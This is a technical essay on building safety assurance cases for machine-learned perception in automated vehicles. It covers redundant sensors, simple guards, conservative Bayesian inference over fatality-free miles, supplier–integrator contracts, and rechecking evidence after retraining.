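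The argument needs four premises:

- each subsystem can recognise every dangerous situation by itself;
- no pair makes joint mistakes more often than *c* allows;
- the recorded driving represents the driving in use;
- the voting software, and anything else the subsystems share, works.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* is intended to meet the requirement that each subsystem stand alone. One channel uses cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each builds a complete model of the surroundings. Sensors that each cover only part of the scene would not meet the requirement. However, the majority calculation doesn't apply directly to a system with two channels.

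The value of *c* is the weak point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while the opposite is true of cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect it to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report objects that aren't there, which count as different mistakes. This is a sensible account of some causes, but it doesn't measure *c*. In the nuScenes data, the camera and lidar detectors often missed the same objects, whether or not there was fog.

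Those data give a value for *c* of about 1.8 within 10 metres. This offers little reassurance, because with miss rates that high *c* could not have exceeded 5.3, even if the camera had also missed every object the lidar missed. For subsystems that fail once in 77,000 hours, *c* could be as high as 77,000. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make it about 780, and the bound on dangerous mistakes would be 780 times the target.

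Gottschalk and colleagues show why developers can't easily settle this with data. They estimate that directly demonstrating better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction to a factor of about 100, which leaves 15 billion. Demonstrating that the correlation is low enough for the full reduction takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because developers have to collect enough data for both subsystems to fail together, which is rare.

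A less strict target makes the premise much easier to meet. For a target of 2 crashes per million miles, each of the three subsystems could fail as often as once in about 320 hours at 30 mph, and a correlation of 0.01 would raise the bound only fourfold. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask for a time between failures at least as good as human statistics. They call this critical but not sufficient, and also require eliminating unreasonable risks.

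### A guard that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. One channel can be complex, such as an ML sensor, but the other, the guard, must be simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it never fails in the operating domain. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this result when they say such a guard supports very strong claims about the whole system.

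The reasoning is short. The system fails only if the sensor and the guard both fail, and the guard can fail only if it contains a fault. Whether it contains a fault is a fact about its design, which stays the same whichever pedestrian comes next. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(sensor fails) × P(guard contains a fault).

If the sensor fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the engineers judge that there is a 1% chance the guard contains any fault, the chance that the system fails in a given encounter is at most 1 in 100,000. If they instead know only that the guard fails in 1% of encounters, the system could fail in as many as 1 in 1,000, because the guard's failures might include all of the sensor's.

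The result holds only if perfection is a realistic possibility, the guard covers the hazard in question, and the recovery works whenever the guard triggers it. Random hardware failures need a separate allowance. The engineers' doubts about the sensor and the guard must also be independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they misunderstood the hazard in a way that defeats both. If they cautiously assume that the system then always fails, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

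The bound is also an average over what the engineers don't know. Every car of a given model has the same guard software. There is a 99% chance that the guard never fails in any of them, and a 1% chance that the whole fleet may fail as often as once in 1,000 encounters. A regulator might reasonably want to limit the second possibility as well as the average.

The method suits the airspace guard well. But a guard that uses ML to find pedestrians can't plausibly be perfect, so its developers still have to estimate how often it fails together with the sensor.

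### How much trust the ML part needs

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object to a shift of attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and want developers to start from the whole system. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that when developers can give only weak assurance for one component, another generally has to compensate. Their usual example is a strongly assured guard.

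The opposing view is that the safety argument must rest partly on the ML component, because some perception tasks have no simple guard. Radar can detect a solid object ahead without any ML, but it can't tell a red light from a green one or recognise a child about to step off the kerb. Hawkins and colleagues' AMLAS and Salay and colleagues' ISCaP both set out evidence for the learned component. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* combines the two approaches, with a monitor for the detector and a safety case that relies on the detector's measured performance.

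Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They write that developers of systems such as self-driving cars need both perspectives, and they describe a spectrum between full trust in the ML parts and none. They object to relying on trained perception as if careful development and testing had assured it. They also see no feasible way to validate independence between two ML systems at the level a strong claim requires, although tests can support modest confidence. Some situations are hard for every system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a crash in San Francisco in which another car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and they doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

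One proposed compromise is modeled on nuclear power stations, which have a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and an assured shutdown system as the last resort. In a car, a main ML system would drive, a different ML system would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency brake would back up both. The second ML system needs its own perception, or it will miss what the main system misses.

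In this arrangement, the only claim the case needs about the second ML system is that it keeps the emergency brake from acting too often. If the main system alone would trigger the brake every 1,000 miles and the second system resolves 90% of those situations, the brake acts every 10,000 miles. If the two systems' failures coincide more than expected and the second system resolves only half, the brake acts every 2,000 miles. Passengers would notice the difference, but the safety claim would still hold for every hazard that the brake covers.

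Bloomfield and Rushby suggest widening that coverage with several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the brakes. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and limit the speed. A selector would choose the right guard, and developers would have to assure the selector too.

The dispute is therefore largely about coverage. Suppose that perception errors would cause 1,000 crashes per million miles without a guard, that 80% of these are forward collisions, and that an emergency brake prevents 99% of those. The car would still have 208 crashes per million miles, of which 200 are of kinds the brake doesn't address. A perfect brake would prevent only the other 8. To reduce the 200 to 2, developers need either more guards or a hundredfold reduction in the perception errors that cause those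 crashes. The second option requires evidence about the ML part itself.

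## Combining tests, simulation and field experience into one degree of confidence

A developer whose system case relies partly on an ML sensor will have several kinds of evidence about the sensor, from scores on public photographs to miles driven on the road. The sixth premise of the inference from sensor to vehicle is that this evidence, taken together, justifies the developer's stated confidence.

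### Four layers of evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues sort the evidence in their templates into four layers by the environment it comes from. The layers apply to both the sensor and the whole vehicle.

| Layer | Typical result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generic benchmark | Average precision on COCO's everyday photographs | The photographs don't represent the operating domain |
| Development tests | Recall on labelled images of traffic lights | Recorded images don't react to the car |
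| Simulation | Share of simulated encounters without a collision | Images and road users may be unrealistic |
| Real trials | Disengagements, or conflicts with other sensors, per mile | Dangerous situations are rare and hard to repeat |

In a simulator, developers can stage an accident safely and repeat it exactly, but the sensor may receive blocky figures, moving trees or pedestrians who run impossibly fast. Connecting the real vehicle computer to the simulator removes doubts about the computer, but doubts about the images remain. A test track supplies real images with little risk to the public. Public roads add unplanned events, but faults are harder to trace there.

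No formula turns a COCO score into disengagements per mile, and an average of the two would be meaningless. The templates therefore attach a side claim to the step that combines them, and Bloomfield and colleagues call it "extremely important and technically challenging". In their scheme, evidence from development provides an initial belief about the sensor, which the trials then confirm or change. The side claim must justify both the initial belief and the method of updating it.

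### Miles without a fatality

Developers could avoid the problem by driving the finished car until the road evidence is sufficient on its own. Suppose the car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of *n* miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most *p*, developers must drive so far that a car with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

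e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

The same formula gave the 300 encounters needed to show that a detector misses at most 1% of people in fog. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so for a car to match them,

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about fatalities and injuries. One claim about fatalities would require 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need five and a half years to cover that distance, with no change to the software. If one fatality occurred, the requirement would rise to 435 million miles. Some of the claims Kalra and Paddock consider would take hundreds of billions of miles to test.

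Adding up the miles driven by successive software versions doesn't solve this. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. These models extrapolate the trend in failures as developers fix faults. After correction for past bias, their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The paper recommends using such forecasts to plan tests but not to support safety claims. The latest update may have made the car much worse, and the models can't reflect that until the next failure.

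### A partial prior and its worst case

Zhao and colleagues' main proposal is conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which uses earlier evidence to reduce the miles required. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior) and then updates these probabilities with test results. Nobody can justify such a detailed prior for a new car, and when failures are rare, the invented details can determine the answer. CBI asks for only two beliefs:

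- there is a probability θ that the fatality rate meets an engineering goal ε;
- the rate is no lower than some tiny floor, because a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. CBI uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after *k* fatal crashes in *n* miles. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior allows only two possible rates, one for a "good" car that meets the goal and one for a "bad" car that violates the claim. The confidence is then

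θ × L(good) / [θ × L(good) + (1 − θ) × L(bad)], where L(x) = x^k × (1 − x)^(n − k).

If there have been no fatalities, the good car's rate is exactly ε and the bad car's rate is just above the claimed limit *p*. These are the two rates that a clean record distinguishes least well. For 95% confidence, the formula gives

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε).

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, so *p* is 1.09 × 10^−8. The goal is to be 100 times safer, so ε is 1.09 × 10^−10. They give the mileages for θ = 90% and θ = 10%, and the other rows follow from the formula.

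| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 75% | 171 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

A developer who is already 95% sure of the claim before testing doesn't have to drive at all, while one who is 10% sure must drive much further than the 275 million miles the classical calculation requires. Ten million failure-free miles lower the required prior confidence only from 95% to 94.5%. With any test programme that is feasible before launch, nearly all the confidence in this claim comes from the prior.

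The prior is also a strong claim, since it concerns a car that has only one fatal crash in about 9 billion miles. If doubts about the first five premises add up to 25%, as in the earlier example, the prior is only 75% and the developers must drive 171 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They concede that nobody has yet found a way to justify priors strong enough for the reliability people want from self-driving cars.

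CBI is more practical when the target is less strict. Suppose the claim for a robot that inspects offshore rigs is at most one failure in 1,000 miles, and the goal is one in 10,000. If developers start out 90% confident that the robot meets the goal, it needs about 830 miles without a failure to support the claim, compared with 3,000 in the classical calculation. The same arithmetic applies to a sensor if developers count independent encounters instead of miles.

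Simulation is easiest to include in this scheme if confidence is expressed as odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and n clean miles multiply the odds by e^(n(p − ε)). Suppose a developer starts at even odds and the car passes a very large number of simulated tests. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator misrepresents dangerous situations so badly that even a bad car would pass, the tests can raise the odds to at most 10 to 1, however many there are. Reaching 19 to 1 then requires a further factor of 1.9 from driving, which takes about 60 million miles instead of 273 million. Beyond some point, evidence that the simulator is realistic raises confidence more than further simulated tests do.

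### When something has gone wrong

With a prior of 90%, a single fatality raises the miles needed to show that the car matches human drivers from 69 million to about 1.56 billion. Under the worst prior, a good car is now almost perfect, with a fatality rate at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^−15 per mile. Such a car would hardly ever have a fatality, so one is strong evidence that the car is bad. If the developers could justify a floor of 10^−12, about 920 million miles would be enough, over 600 million fewer. The choice of floor makes no difference if there have been no fatalities.

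Zhao and colleagues list 243 million miles for the classical method after one fatality, which is less than the 275 million it requires after no fatalities. The 243 million figure appears to come from an approximation that is unsuitable for such small counts. The exact calculation gives the 435 million mentioned above.

The level of detail in the failure records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log records failures without their type, a calculation based on the total number of failures can be far too optimistic, even if it is meant to be conservative.

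If the assessor has assumed a floor only for the two failure rates combined, one missed danger reduces the worst-case confidence in the monitor to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. This happens because a good monitor could then be one whose only failures are needless interventions, and such a monitor could not have missed the danger. The calculation that ignores the type of failure lets confidence recover. Salako and Muhammad recommend that assessors who don't know the types calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and use the lowest. Assessors can avoid this fall to zero if they have evidence for a separate floor on each type of failure, for instance from comparable detectors.

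Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If the monitor triggers braking and no collision follows, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor, usually in simulation, so even field results can depend on a simulator.

Salako and Muhammad also examine doubts about whether successive results are independent. In their example, failure-free results raise the worst-case confidence at first, but after a while further successes lower it towards zero. A very long run without failures can be likely even for a poor monitor if conditions have stayed easy. Their claims concern failures per classification, which they don't convert into an accident rate.

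### An error budget for a stop-sign detector

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IESE divide a component's permitted failure probability among several sources of error. Their example is a detector that decides whether an image contains a stop sign. Its output is unsafe if it misses a sign without warning that the answer may be wrong. They assume that a fault tree or similar analysis has already set the target, which is to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of an unsafe output is at most 0.002.

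Their bound on the probability of an unsafe output is

m × (1 − o − c) + o × (1 − g).

- *m* is the upper confidence limit on the miss rate in tests.
- *o* is the probability that the detector is outside its intended scope, which in the example is public roads in Germany as they looked when the developers tested it. The formula assumes that it always fails there.
- *c* is the share of misses that a check catches while the car is driving.
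- *g* is the share of out-of-scope use that another check catches.

Each item changes the miss rate that the tests may show:

| Items included so far | Highest permitted *m* |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 |
| Detector is out of scope in 1 case in 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| A check catches at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 |
| 1 test label in 1,000 is wrong | 0.0015 |

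This calculation counts only the share of misses that the run-time checks have been shown to catch. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the developers may claim only the lower confidence limit of 30%. Kläs and colleagues advise against claiming any figure for general detectors of unfamiliar images, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. A satellite position, by contrast, shows fairly reliably whether the car has left Germany.

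The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every wrong label conceals a miss. If the argument uses tests alone, this assumption reduces the permitted number of misses in 100,000 images from 148 to 63. Checking the labels more carefully could therefore strengthen the case as much as improving the detector.

The 99.99% confidence level is less secure than it looks. It applies to the statistical limits on *m* and *c* separately, so both hold with at least 99.98% confidence. The out-of-scope probability relies partly on expert judgement, which has no confidence level derived from testing. The limits also assume that the images are independent. If the 100,000 images showed 2,000 signs, 50 times each, and the detector either found a sign in all 50 images or missed it in all 50, the effective sample size would be 2,000. Even if the detector found every sign, the upper limit on its miss rate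 would be 0.0046, more than twice the target.

### Passing confidence up the argument

Many claims in an assurance case, such as the claim that the hazard analysis is complete, don't come with an error rate. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign every claim, assumption and piece of evidence three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Where there are counts of favourable and unfavourable observations, the uncertainty is 2 / (total observations + 2), as in CUBICS, and belief and disbelief share the rest in proportion to those counts. Otherwise, experts estimate the three numbers.

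A method called subjective logic then combines them. It uses one operation when a claim needs all its subclaims, another when any one of several alternatives is enough, and a third when several bodies of evidence support the same claim. Each link in the argument also has numbers for how far the conclusion follows if the premise is true and if it is false, so developers have to quantify the step that a side claim would justify in words.

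Herd and colleagues demonstrate this on a small argument with three pieces of evidence, to which they assign beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top claim then has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. If all three pieces of evidence were certain, the belief in the top claim would still be only 0.86, because each link has a belief of 0.95. Developers can use this result to see that better evidence alone can't bring them to 95%.

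The result also depends on how finely the developers divide the argument. If they rewrite one link as two and give each a belief of 0.95, the resulting belief falls from 0.95 to about 0.90, even though the sensor hasn't changed. With ten such links in a row, it falls to about 0.60. The developers could give the smaller steps higher figures, but the method doesn't require them to.

### The same evidence twice

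Two of the main methods for combining evidence in subjective logic assume the evidence is independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several measures come from the same dataset or model. Suppose a detector finds 98 of 100 pedestrians, which gives an uncertainty of 2/102, or about 0.020. If the developers enter recall and another score from the same images as independent evidence, the method adds up the counts as if the detector had found 196 of 200. The uncertainty halves to 0.010, although the second score adds no new evidence. For dependent evidence, Herd and colleagues provide an operation that averages instead of adding, which would leave the uncertainty at 0.020. They leave a systematic treatment of shared sources to future work.

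Double counting can also enter CBI through the prior. Suppose a developer is 81% sure that the car meets its goal. With the two-rate prior from the example above, 69 million fatality-free miles raise this to 90%. If someone then enters the 90% as the prior and applies the same miles again, the result is 95%, which meets the case's target even though the miles justify only 90%.

In practice the overlap will probably be harder to find. A simulator may replay recorded road trials, or its model of sensor errors may come from the images that the developers used to measure recall. A labelling mistake that makes the detector look better than it is will then improve the results of both the development tests and the simulation, so agreement between them is little evidence that the labels are right. Developers can still use such a simulation for what it adds about braking and planning, but they need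 to record which datasets, models and simulators each result depends on, and claim credit only for new information.

### Whether one number is enough

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases (12 methods, according to slides by Rushby, 2017). They found that the methods can yield implausible results, and that there is little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by practising safety engineers. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer, not a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The paper by Herd and colleagues, which came ten years later, also relies on a constructed example, so this part of the criticism applies to it too.

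Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measure. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024), which Bloomfield and Rushby co-wrote, instead names three perspectives: positive (roughly, how well the argument and evidence support the claim), negative (how hard anyone has looked for defeaters) and residual doubts (which doubts remain). A single figure would merge these. For example, two cases might both reach 95% confidence, one because the test was small and the other because there is a 5% chance that the requirement omits a hazard, but more testing would help only the first.

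Bloomfield's slides for NCC Group (2024) still use probabilities. They include a "conservative sum of doubts", which adds up the doubt in each claim, as in the 25% calculation for the five premises, and doesn't require independence. The guaranteed confidence therefore falls quickly as a case grows. With 20 necessary claims at 99% each, it is 80%, and with 100 such claims it is zero. The slides present these calculations as a way to explore assessments and trade-offs rather than to deliver a verdict.

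One argument for quantifying confidence is that regulators already accept different amounts of assurance for different risks. According to Rushby's slides, the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for software at Level D. Rushby considers quantification because someone who drops 45 objectives should have some idea of how much confidence is lost. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect some uncertainty to remain for any complex AI-based system and want developers to be open about how strong their claims are. A number can help developers do this if they state its assumptions.

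The objection is weakest against limits calculated from test counts, such as the 275 million miles, because others can check what the number means and whether its conditions hold. Figures such as a 90% prior or a 0.95 belief in a link are more vulnerable, since they are opinions even when the calculation around them is exact. One remedy is to start from the desired confidence and calculate the prior it requires. After 100 million fatality-free miles, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers needs a prior of about 87% that it is 100 times safer. Reviewers can then ask whether the evidence about the sensor, the guards and the links between them justifies 87%.

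## Dividing the case between supplier, integrator and regulator

A carmaker that has to justify such a figure often buys its pedestrian detector from another company. The supplier has the training images, the test records and the engineers who built the model. The carmaker, as the integrator, knows where the camera sits, how the planner reacts and which hazards matter. Each company can write the part of the case it has evidence for, but somebody has to judge whether the parts fit together.

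### Modular cases and contracts

A modular assurance case consists of separate documents that refer to each other's claims. The carmaker's case might contain the claim that the detector reports pedestrians in time and cite the supplier's case instead of evidence. Version 3 of GSN has an extension for this. Adelard, which sells software for drawing such cases, promotes it for systems whose parts come from different departments or companies. Engineers try to match the documents to the parts, so that replacing one part affects only one document.

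A contract connects the two documents by specifying what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, add two entries, one for the strength of the evidence and one for whether the guarantee is confirmed or still a design target. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) proposes a similar form for factory equipment, with a condition, a property and a confidence.

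A contract for a pedestrian detector could look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about installation | The supplier's camera, 1.4 to 1.6 metres above the road, facing straight ahead and taking 10 images a second |
| Assumptions about use | Daylight without fog, speeds up to 50 km/h, pedestrians upright and at least half visible |
| Guarantee | In at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, the detector reports the pedestrian by the time the car is 40 metres away and places them within 50 cm |
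| Confidence | 95%, from 3,000 independent encounters without a failure |
| Status | Confirmed on the supplier's test car |

Like BMW's framework, the guarantee counts encounters instead of frames. With a one-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so 40 metres is enough. From 60 km/h it needs about 44 metres. A carmaker that raised the top speed to 60 km/h would need a new contract, even if the detector worked equally well at that speed.

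The carmaker also has to check whether 999 in 1,000 is good enough. Suppose it wants the car to stop for 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians, and has shown that the tracker, planner and brakes succeed in 9,995 of 10,000 encounters in which the detector reports in time. The detector must then succeed with a probability of at least

0.999 / 0.9995 ≈ 0.9995.

If the safety requirement allows one failure in 2,000 encounters but the detector's contract allows one in 1,000, the carmaker needs a better detector, a second sensor or a guard. *Pacti* (2023) describes software that automates this kind of calculation. In one example, the software derives the lowest detection rates at a pedestrian crossing that would satisfy both a vehicle's safety contract and its controller's contract.

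Some contracts use no probabilities. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts". For each true state of the vehicle, a contract gives a set that must contain every reading the perception system could output in a stated range of environments. For example, if a car is 20 cm left of the lane's centre, the contract might allow any reading from 0 to 40 cm. If engineers can prove that the car stays in its lane whichever of these readings the controller receives, they don't need to know how often each one occurs. However, the proof no longer applies if a single reading falls outside the set, and testing a finite number of images can't rule that out.

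In principle, each component's guarantee can support the next component's assumptions, from the camera to the brakes. Herd and colleagues envisage this for CUBICS but have tried it only on single components. They note that safety cases in industry currently combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. The connection between two contracts will therefore often depend on an engineer's judgement.

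### Building a detector before its vehicle is known

A supplier that sells to several carmakers has to write its contract before it knows the vehicle. ISO 26262 allows this and calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle and its safety requirements, develops the product to fit them, and delivers the product with a list of those assumptions. The integrator then checks the assumptions against the real vehicle. If one is wrong, either the supplier or the integrator has to change its product or provide new evidence.

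*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) suggests that this workflow could help organise the development of a perception system while the rest of the driving function is unknown. The suggestion is tentative because ISO 26262 was not written with automated driving or ML in mind.

Graydon and Bate call the contracts of such components "guesses about what might be required". Their example is software that estimates how much fuel a lorry has left. It has neither mass nor energy, so it can't hurt anyone directly. But if it overestimates the fuel, the driver may run out, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine loses power. Its developers can't tell how much an error matters unless they know about the vehicle. Similarly, a supplier of pedestrian detectors can't know whether a false alarm will sound a chime or trigger full braking,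 so it can't know how many false alarms are acceptable.

According to Graydon and Bate, an integrator can reuse the supplier's case if three conditions hold:

- the requirement the supplier assumed covers the one that the integrator derived from its own hazard analysis;
- the documented assumptions are true of the vehicle;
- the integrator's safety analysts find nothing else in the new setting that undermines the evidence.

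They also recommend separating evidence that an assessor can check once from evidence that each integrator must produce again. For a detector, the first kind would include checks of the labels and an argument that the test plan covers the requirements. The second kind includes any result that depends on the vehicle's hardware. Engineers who compile the same source code for a different processor have to run the tests again. So does a carmaker that compresses a neural network to fit its own chip, because rounding the weights may change some detections.

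A contract can also be too specific. In another of Graydon and Bate's examples, the contract guarantees that a fuel reading comes from three redundant sensors. If the supplier later wants to use one extremely reliable sensor instead, the integrator has to revise its argument, although the reading may be just as good. A guarantee about the reading itself would avoid this.

### A camera mounted too high

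Suppose a van maker buys the detector in the example contract and mounts the camera 2.26 metres above the road, which is 76 cm higher than the supplier's 1.5-metre test position. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, tested the effect of such a change in the CARLA simulator. They trained detectors that locate vehicles in three dimensions from a single image, using images from one camera height, and then tested them at other heights. For one detector, the results were:

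| Camera height in the test | Average precision | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cm lower than in training | 9.5% | 53 cm too far |
| Same as in training | 53.8% | 3 cm too far |
| 76 cm higher than in training | 7.2% | 63 cm too near |
| 76 cm higher, with a detector trained at that height | 62.3% | 3 cm too far |

Raising a camera by Δh makes an object at distance *z* appear lower in the image by

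f × Δh / z

pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 40 metres from the van appears 19 pixels lower than in the supplier's tests. Nearby objects normally appear lower in an image than distant ones, so the detector places the pedestrian too close. If it judged distance only from how far the feet are below the horizon, it would report about 27 metres instead of 40. The average error in the experiment was much smaller. The detector may use other clues as well, such as apparent size, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

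An average error of 63 cm would exceed the 50 cm in the contract. The direction of the error also matters, because the van would tend to brake too early, which is a nuisance and may surprise the driver behind, whereas a small delivery robot with a low camera would tend to brake too late.

The experiment involved vehicles, not pedestrians, so it doesn't establish how often the van would miss someone. The safety case still has a problem, because the camera's position violates an assumption and the supplier's 3,000 encounters therefore no longer support any claim about the van. To resolve this undercutting defeater, the van maker has to move the camera, repeat the tests or obtain a detector trained for the new height. Correcting the distance estimate inside the model may not be enough. Kumar and colleagues' correction raised precision for the high camera from 7.2% to 27.3%, less than half the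 precision achieved by training at that height.

The supplier can reduce such problems by testing a range of positions and including the range in the contract. In simulations for *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), the recall of a roadside detector varied little for camera heights between 2.0 and 3.5 metres but fell above 5 metres. A contract for that detector could reasonably allow any height in the 2.0 to 3.5 metre range. Other properties of the camera may need tighter limits. In *UniDrive* (2024), changing a camera's internal geometry, such as its field of view, caused more difficulty than moving it sideways or turning it.

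An integrator may also be able to estimate the risk of a mismatch before any test drive. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) compares simulated images of identical scenes from different camera arrangements. It proposes a measure of the difference between two arrangements, calculated only from their calibration data. It finds that this measure correlates strongly with the loss of performance. An integrator can use the measure to decide which installations need new tests, but must still run those tests, because the measure ranks arrangements by difficulty without giving the recall in the new position.

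### Assumptions missing from the contract

The van maker could have found the height problem by reading the contract. Some assumptions are harder to find because the supplier doesn't know that it made them. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, installed a published detector on a car with five cameras and gave it the correct calibration for them. It achieved a mean average precision of only 0.041 for vehicles. They then corrected for one difference at a time, without retraining:

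| Corrections so far | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Correct calibration only | 0.041 |
| Images converted to look as if they came from the original cameras | 0.200 |
| Camera height corrected inside the model | 0.207 |
| Memory updated at the original time interval | 0.420 |

The last correction made the largest difference. The detector uses earlier frames, and its developers had trained it on two frames a second. The car's cameras took ten, so the same number of frames covered about a fifth of the time. In a second detector, the faster rate made small position errors look like motion, so parked vehicles seemed to move. Few engineers would expect a faster camera to make a detector worse, so a supplier could easily leave the frame rate out of its contract or specify only a minimum.

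Graydon and Bate argue that nobody can list all the assumptions on which a piece of software depends, and that unrecorded assumptions have caused accidents. So even if every listed assumption holds, an integrator can't conclude that the guarantee does too. It has to analyse and test the detector in its own vehicle. A small test will often reveal a gross mismatch. A detector that fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters will probably show no failures in a test of 100, but if the new position has raised the failure rate to 10%, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 38,000.

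### What to recheck after retraining

Retraining can invalidate the evidence even if the vehicle stays the same. Suppose the supplier adds new images to its training data, and recall rises from 87% to 90% on the same 1,000 test pedestrians:

| | Pedestrians | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 115 | 70 |
| Dusk | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 100 |

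The new version misses fewer people overall but twice as many at dusk. If a miss at dusk is ten times as likely to lead to a crash, the expected number of crashes rises by 40%, because the weighted total of misses goes from 265 to 370.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

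(inputs that were right and are now wrong) / (all inputs).

In the example, the share of people whom the old version found but the new version misses is at least 1.5%, because there are at least 15 such people at dusk. It could be as high as 10%, if the old version found all 100 people whom the new version misses and its own 130 misses were other people. The share can't be calculated from the totals, so the supplier has to compare the two versions person by person.

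Negative flips are a normal result of retraining. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that training a new model on the old data plus additional data leads to a high negative flip rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that flips can also affect predictions the old model made with high confidence, so a supplier can't find them all by rechecking only borderline cases. That paper describes a way to protect what a model has already learned when developers add new classes, but the protection can make the model worse at the new classes. For instance, a supplier that adds e-scooter riders to its detector may have to choose between missing some of them and missing pedestrians the old version detected.

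Some claims in the system case survive a retraining. ISCaP, for example, confines such changes to its lowest claims. How much has to be redone depends on what each claim is about:

| Claim | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and tolerable crash rate | Still valid, unless the new version fails in a new way |
| How often the car meets pedestrians | Still valid |
| Quality of the training and test images | Check the added images and labels |
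| Detector's failure rate in each condition | Test again |
| Share of misses that the guards catch | Test again |
| Chance that a miss leads to a crash | Test again if misses have become longer, closer or more frequent in some situations |

The guards need new tests after the detector is retrained, even if nobody has changed the guards. Suppose the old detector missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the guards caught 95% of those misses, which left 1 dangerous miss in 20,000 encounters. Retraining halves the detector's misses, but mainly removes the kind that the guards used to catch. If the guards now catch only half of the remaining misses, there is 1 dangerous miss in 4,000 encounters, which is five times the old rate.

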